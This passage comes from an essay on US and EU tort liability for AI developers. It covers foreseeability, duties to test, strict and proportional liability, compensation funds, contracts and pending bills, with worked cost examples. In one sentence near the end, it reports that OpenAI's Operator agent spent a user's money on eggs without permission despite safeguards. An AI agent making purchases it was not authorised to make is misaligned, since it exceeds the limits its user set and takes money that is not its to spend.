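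The example assumes that the developer can pay any judgment, cares only about its average costs, and loses nothing else in an accident. If an accident also cost it $20 million in lost sales, whatever the courts decided, the switch would come at 56%, so a company with a reputation to protect is less easily tempted. The example also assumes that the developer knows the probabilities before it tests. A real developer would have only a vague idea of them, and if it had written down a 5% chance of disaster, it could hardly call the disaster unforeseeable.

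Courts are unlikely to excuse anywhere near 40% of failures in floods, fog or ice, because every developer of driving software knows about these hazards. Developers are more likely to escape liability for hazards without a familiar name, such as an odd interaction between diagnostic software and one hospital's records. A judge who described that harm narrowly might well excuse the developer.

Negligence law addresses deliberate ignorance by imposing a duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker made ill by asbestos sued the manufacturers of the materials. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they must test their products. In the example, testing costs $2 million and prevents $4 million of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent under Learned Hand's cost-benefit formula. A developer that skipped testing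 would be liable for the four in every five accidents that testing would have prevented, at an expected cost of $4 million.

But the claimant has to prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test and that it would have revealed the fault. The developer can reply that this accident was among the one in five that the programme would have missed. If claimants succeed in only half of the cases where testing would have helped, the developer's expected cost falls to $2 million, and testing at best lets it break even.

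Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks the incentive problem goes beyond foreseeability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends heavily on them to discover those risks. The regulator's request for Tesla's document "Radar Saves Us" illustrates the concern. Whatever the document contains, a cautious company lawyer who read about the request might advise engineers to write less down.

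### How each rule changes the decision to test

The table applies the same $100 million example to six rules. The figures are the developer's expected costs.

| Rule | If it tests | If it does not | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts excuse 60% of untested failures | $3 million | $2 million | no |
| A presumption of foreseeability cuts the excused share to 30% | $3 million | $3.5 million | yes |
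| Negligence, with a duty to test that claimants can always prove | $2 million to $3 million | $4 million | yes |
| Strict liability | $3 million | $5 million | yes |
| A fund replaces lawsuits, with equal levies on 50 developers | $2.02 million | $0.1 million | no |
| A contract caps damages at $1 million | $2.01 million | $0.05 million | no |

The range under negligence reflects uncertainty about whether a jury would blame a developer that found weaknesses in testing but did not repair them. The liability cap protects the developer only against claims by a deployer that signed the contract.

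### Repairing negligence

Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the versatile systems behind chatbots and AI agents, although many scholars prefer stricter rules. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can adapt to a technology that changes quickly and has many uses, and that it takes better account of an activity's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Product liability also fits some situations poorly, such as when a company uses a model internally but never sells it.

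He proposes that developers owe a duty of care for economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. He also proposes that courts adopt a malfunction rule like one already used in product liability. Under this rule, a claimant could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something much like a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance.

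Driving software is outside Ramakrishnan's subject, but applying the malfunction rule to it would help the injured cyclist a great deal. A car that detects deep water and drives in surely violates legitimate expectations. The rule would help less with a misread scan from an unfamiliar machine, because doctors expect some errors and it's hard to tell from one error whether the software performed unsafely.

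Counting wider benefits can also lead a court to the wrong answer. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes adding the social usefulness of AI to the cost side of the Hand test, so that a developer is careless only if the expected harm exceeds the cost of the precaution plus that usefulness. Suppose a court valued the courier software's usefulness at $3 million. Adding the $2 million cost of the test programme would give $5 million, which is more than the $4 million of expected harm the tests would prevent, so the court would excuse the developer for not running them. It would be wrong to do so, because the public would have had the software either way. Usefulness is relevant only if the precaution reduces it, for instance by delaying the product's release.

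Other proposals would shift the burden of proof. Abungu and Rane would presume foreseeability or unpredictability against developers of some systems. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests presuming the developer liable when an AI agent causes injury by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut this presumption by proving that it had complied or, where no standard exists, that it had implemented and maintained reasonable safeguards.

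Haykel's reason is that developers control the design, training data and safety measures, so they can usually prevent harm most cheaply. That is often true of the software, but less often of the decision to use it in a storm. The proposal also requires the claimant to prove first that the agent departed from good practice and that this caused the injury, which is the evidence claimants find hardest to get. Haykel concedes that AI development lacks clear standards. Still, the presumption doesn't have to be perfect, because in the example it only needs to bring the excused share below 40%.

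### Strict liability and shared uncertainty

Strict liability removes the incentive to stay ignorant more directly. The developer pays whether or not it foresaw the failure, so a test report cannot make it liable where it otherwise would not be, although the report may still help claimants prove a defect or win punitive damages. A narrow exception could protect the developer where a natural disaster would have caused the same harm without the AI system, but a court could still refuse to excuse a developer merely because the disaster was unprecedented.

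Erdélyi and Erdélyi oppose strict liability for all AI. They argue that lawmakers designed the strict rules for other dangers, that applying them everywhere would stifle innovation, and that using them merely to avoid the question of fault is inconsistent. They add that strict liability also rests on foreseeability, since the law imposes it on people who can recognise and control a source of danger. These are good reasons against applying strict liability to every program that uses machine learning, but much weaker ones against applying it to a car or a surgical robot, whose dangers are obvious even when a particular accident is not.

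A developer could still escape liability when nobody can tell whether its system made a difference. Suppose AI software controls a city's flood gates. With good software, the gates fail in 1% of years because of the weather alone, and with poor software they fail in 1.8%. After a failure, the chance that the poor software was responsible is 0.8 divided by 1.8, or 44%. A court that requires a probability above 50% would never hold the developer liable, even though its poor software adds $800,000 a year of expected harm if each failure causes a $100 million loss.

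Under proportional liability, the developer would pay 44% of each loss, an average of $800,000 a year, which is exactly the harm it added. The ordinary rule can also make the developer pay too much. If poor software raised the chance of failure to 5%, the probability that the software caused a given failure would be 80%, and the developer would pay $5 million a year for $4 million of added harm. Shavell prefers proportional liability for this reason, and Faure and colleagues suggest it where an operator's carelessness only raised the chance or the size of a loss.

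Under proportional liability, an individual victim recovers only 44% of the loss even if the software caused the failure. It therefore suits repeated losses whose causes nobody can identify. A court should not use it when the developer's logs would show what caused the failure.

### Compensation funds

Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose supplementing liability with guarantee schemes like those that protect customers when a bank or insurer fails. The AI industry would pay for all or part of the schemes. They would quickly compensate people whose claims would be hard or impossible to win in court because the failure was unforeseeable or the lawsuit too expensive or complex.

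A fund helps bystanders more than any fault rule, since victims need not prove what the developer could have known. But it weakens developers' incentive to take care. If a fund replaced lawsuits and 50 developers contributed equally, a developer that skipped the $2 million test would add $4 million to the fund's expected payments but pay only $80,000 of it. To correct this, the fund would have to charge careless developers more or recover its payments from them, and either would require deciding who had been careless. A fund that covered only claims that fail in court would avoid most of this problem.

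One of Erdélyi and Erdélyi's examples of unpredictable AI is a program for telling wolves from huskies that mistook huskies in the snow for wolves, but the researchers who trained it had intended this mistake. They used only wolf pictures with snow in the background and husky pictures without it. A developer today should expect a model to rely on irrelevant backgrounds and can test for it. As such mistakes become well known, fewer failures will remain that only a fund could compensate.

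### Operating limits as a rule of liability

Another approach is to require developers to say which conditions they have tested and, where they can, to limit the product to those conditions. If an accident then happened in an untested condition that the developer had neither disclosed nor blocked, that would count against the developer, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the accident. The EU's AI Act and the advice of US accident investigators after the 2016 Tesla crash are both steps towards this approach.

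This changes the developer's choice. Suppose courier work in heavy rain would earn the developer $1.5 million, testing would cost $3 million in all, and releasing the cars untested would cost $5 million. The developer would block the software in heavy rain. If the work were worth $4 million, it would test. In either case, the developer gains nothing by not knowing the risk, and a court does not have to guess what the developer might have imagined.

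Developers could abuse such a rule by declaring limits so narrow that nearly every use falls outside them. A developer's advertising should therefore count against its declared limits, as it does under Colorado's rule for discrimination claims. Blocking use outside the limits can also do harm, since a hospital whose specialists are stuck at home in a storm may prefer uncertain software to none. The developer could let the hospital override the limit after a clear warning, with a record of who decided, and the hospital should then carry more of the risk.

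### Contract instead of tort

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2025 that contracts are the best way for businesses to divide foreseeable losses. He imagined AI systems negotiating a separate contract for each commercial use, with terms based on its measured risk. A florist might get a generous indemnity and a hospital a much smaller one. The contracts could also provide compensation for outsiders, and lawmakers could set minimum terms and require developers to publish basic information. In exchange, developers would get a shield against tort claims.

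Ball's proposal would let the courier firm compare offers, know in advance what it would receive, and avoid the unpredictability of a jury trial. But the standard terms that developers now offer, with their low liability caps, are very different.

A reader's comment under the essay raises the main objection, which is that a bystander has no contract with the developer and no duty to make one. The terms a bystander would accept depend on what tort law would give them without a contract, so a contract cannot replace that law. Leaving the loss with the bystander is also a policy choice, and usually a bad one, because the developer could have made the system safer and the bystander could not. The objection seems decisive for the cyclist, but it does not affect Ball's argument about losses between two companies that can both bargain.

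Ball did not want to leave everything to contract. He thought defending software's traditional freedom from liability was the riskiest course for developers, because judges could end that freedom without a new statute. He also considered two compromises, a central regulator and an agreed set of best practices, both of which would protect developers that complied. He accepted that contracts alone would not deal with catastrophic risks, which managers tend to avoid thinking about.

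### Losses too large for anyone to pay

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) discusses AI failures that could harm a whole society, for instance by disabling critical infrastructure. The term "black swan", popularised by the writer Nassim Taleb, means an event that is rare, has extreme effects, and looks predictable only afterwards. Companies that build AI do not bear the cost of harm spread across society, so they have little reason to install enough safeguards.

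Abolishing the foreseeability defence would not solve this problem. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion loss, and its developer is worth $2 billion. The expected loss to society is $50 million, but the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million. Even under strict liability, a $10 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth its cost to society but not to the developer.

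Kolt proposes regulation that prepares for such events, based on five principles: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and a recalibrated approach to risk. Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and wants public bodies or independent experts to check in advance that developers investigate and reduce the risks. Ball suggests that collective insurance, like that of the American nuclear industry, could be a long-term answer. Insurance would provide more money for victims, but it would improve safety only if insurers charged riskier developers more, which is difficult when nobody has good figures for the risk.

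### Bills to shield developers

Two bills from 2025 would have protected developers in exchange for openness. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, would give a developer immunity for errors its system makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses it, leaving the professional responsible. The developer would have to publish documentation of the system's training data, limits and known ways of failing, and would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or fraudulently.

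Ramakrishnan fears that tort law discourages disclosure, which the RISE Act would reward. But a developer that disclosed a weakness would have little reason to repair it. If it stated that its software was unreliable on portable scanners and a doctor used it with one during a storm, the patient could claim only against the doctor. The bill would not protect the courier's developer, whose customers are not licensed professionals like doctors.

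In California, Senate Bill 813 would let the attorney general authorise private organisations to audit and certify AI developers. Certified developers would have a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. Haykel objects that the organisations would need developers as clients and might compete for them by being lenient, that an audit could become outdated within weeks or months, and that the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. If an audit missed a hazard, the developer would also keep the defence when its system failed in conditions nobody had tested.

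Other drafts could weaken state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year pause on some state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the pause would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Ordinary negligence and product liability would probably remain in force, because they apply to every business. California's ban on defendants blaming the AI is less certain to remain, because it singles out AI, though it governs arguments in court and not model development.

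*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. If victims could not sue for a breach of that duty because only the government could enforce it, and courts also read the override to include injury claims, developers would gain far more protection than an act of God defence gives them.

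### Bills to extend liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and allow product liability claims over them in federal court. In the fall of 2026, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable, but only for hacking (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

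Trahan's draft CLAIM Act comes closer to addressing the cyclist's problem. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 7 October). The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

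Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while states and private claimants went ahead on their own, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026)). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Senate Bill 813 belonged to California's two-year session that ended in November 2026.

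Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and plan bills on independent testing, consumer protection and possibly the liability of AI companies (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). President Trump could veto them, so a new federal liability rule would probably need support from both parties. For now, the courier's case would still fall mostly under state law.

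### Where developers are likely to escape

A developer is least likely to escape liability when its system injures a stranger during a familiar kind of event, such as a flood. It would then do better to dispute that the system was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, than to argue that the conditions were unforeseeable.

Developers are much more likely to escape liability when the loss is only financial. American courts generally refuse tort claims for purely financial losses, and for damage that a defective product does only to itself. When robotaxis stopped during San Francisco's power failure, a shop that lost a day's trade because of a blocked street would have had a very weak claim, even if the blockage was foreseeable. The new European directive does not cover companies' losses either.

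A developer may also escape liability because a loss is too small to sue over. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a newspaper reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent it. If the same thing happened to 100,000 users, they would lose more than $3 million in total, but hardly any would sue. A regulator or a fund could deal with such losses better than a court.

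Deployers with little bargaining power are in the worst position. Their contracts normally limit what they can recover, and rules on shared fault may take away the rest. By Haykel's count, Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia bar claimants from recovering damages if they are even 1% at fault. Another 33 states do so when the claimant's share reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. A courier firm in Virginia that sued over its wrecked car could recover nothing because a dispatcher missed one weather alert, and the developer would not need an act of God defence.
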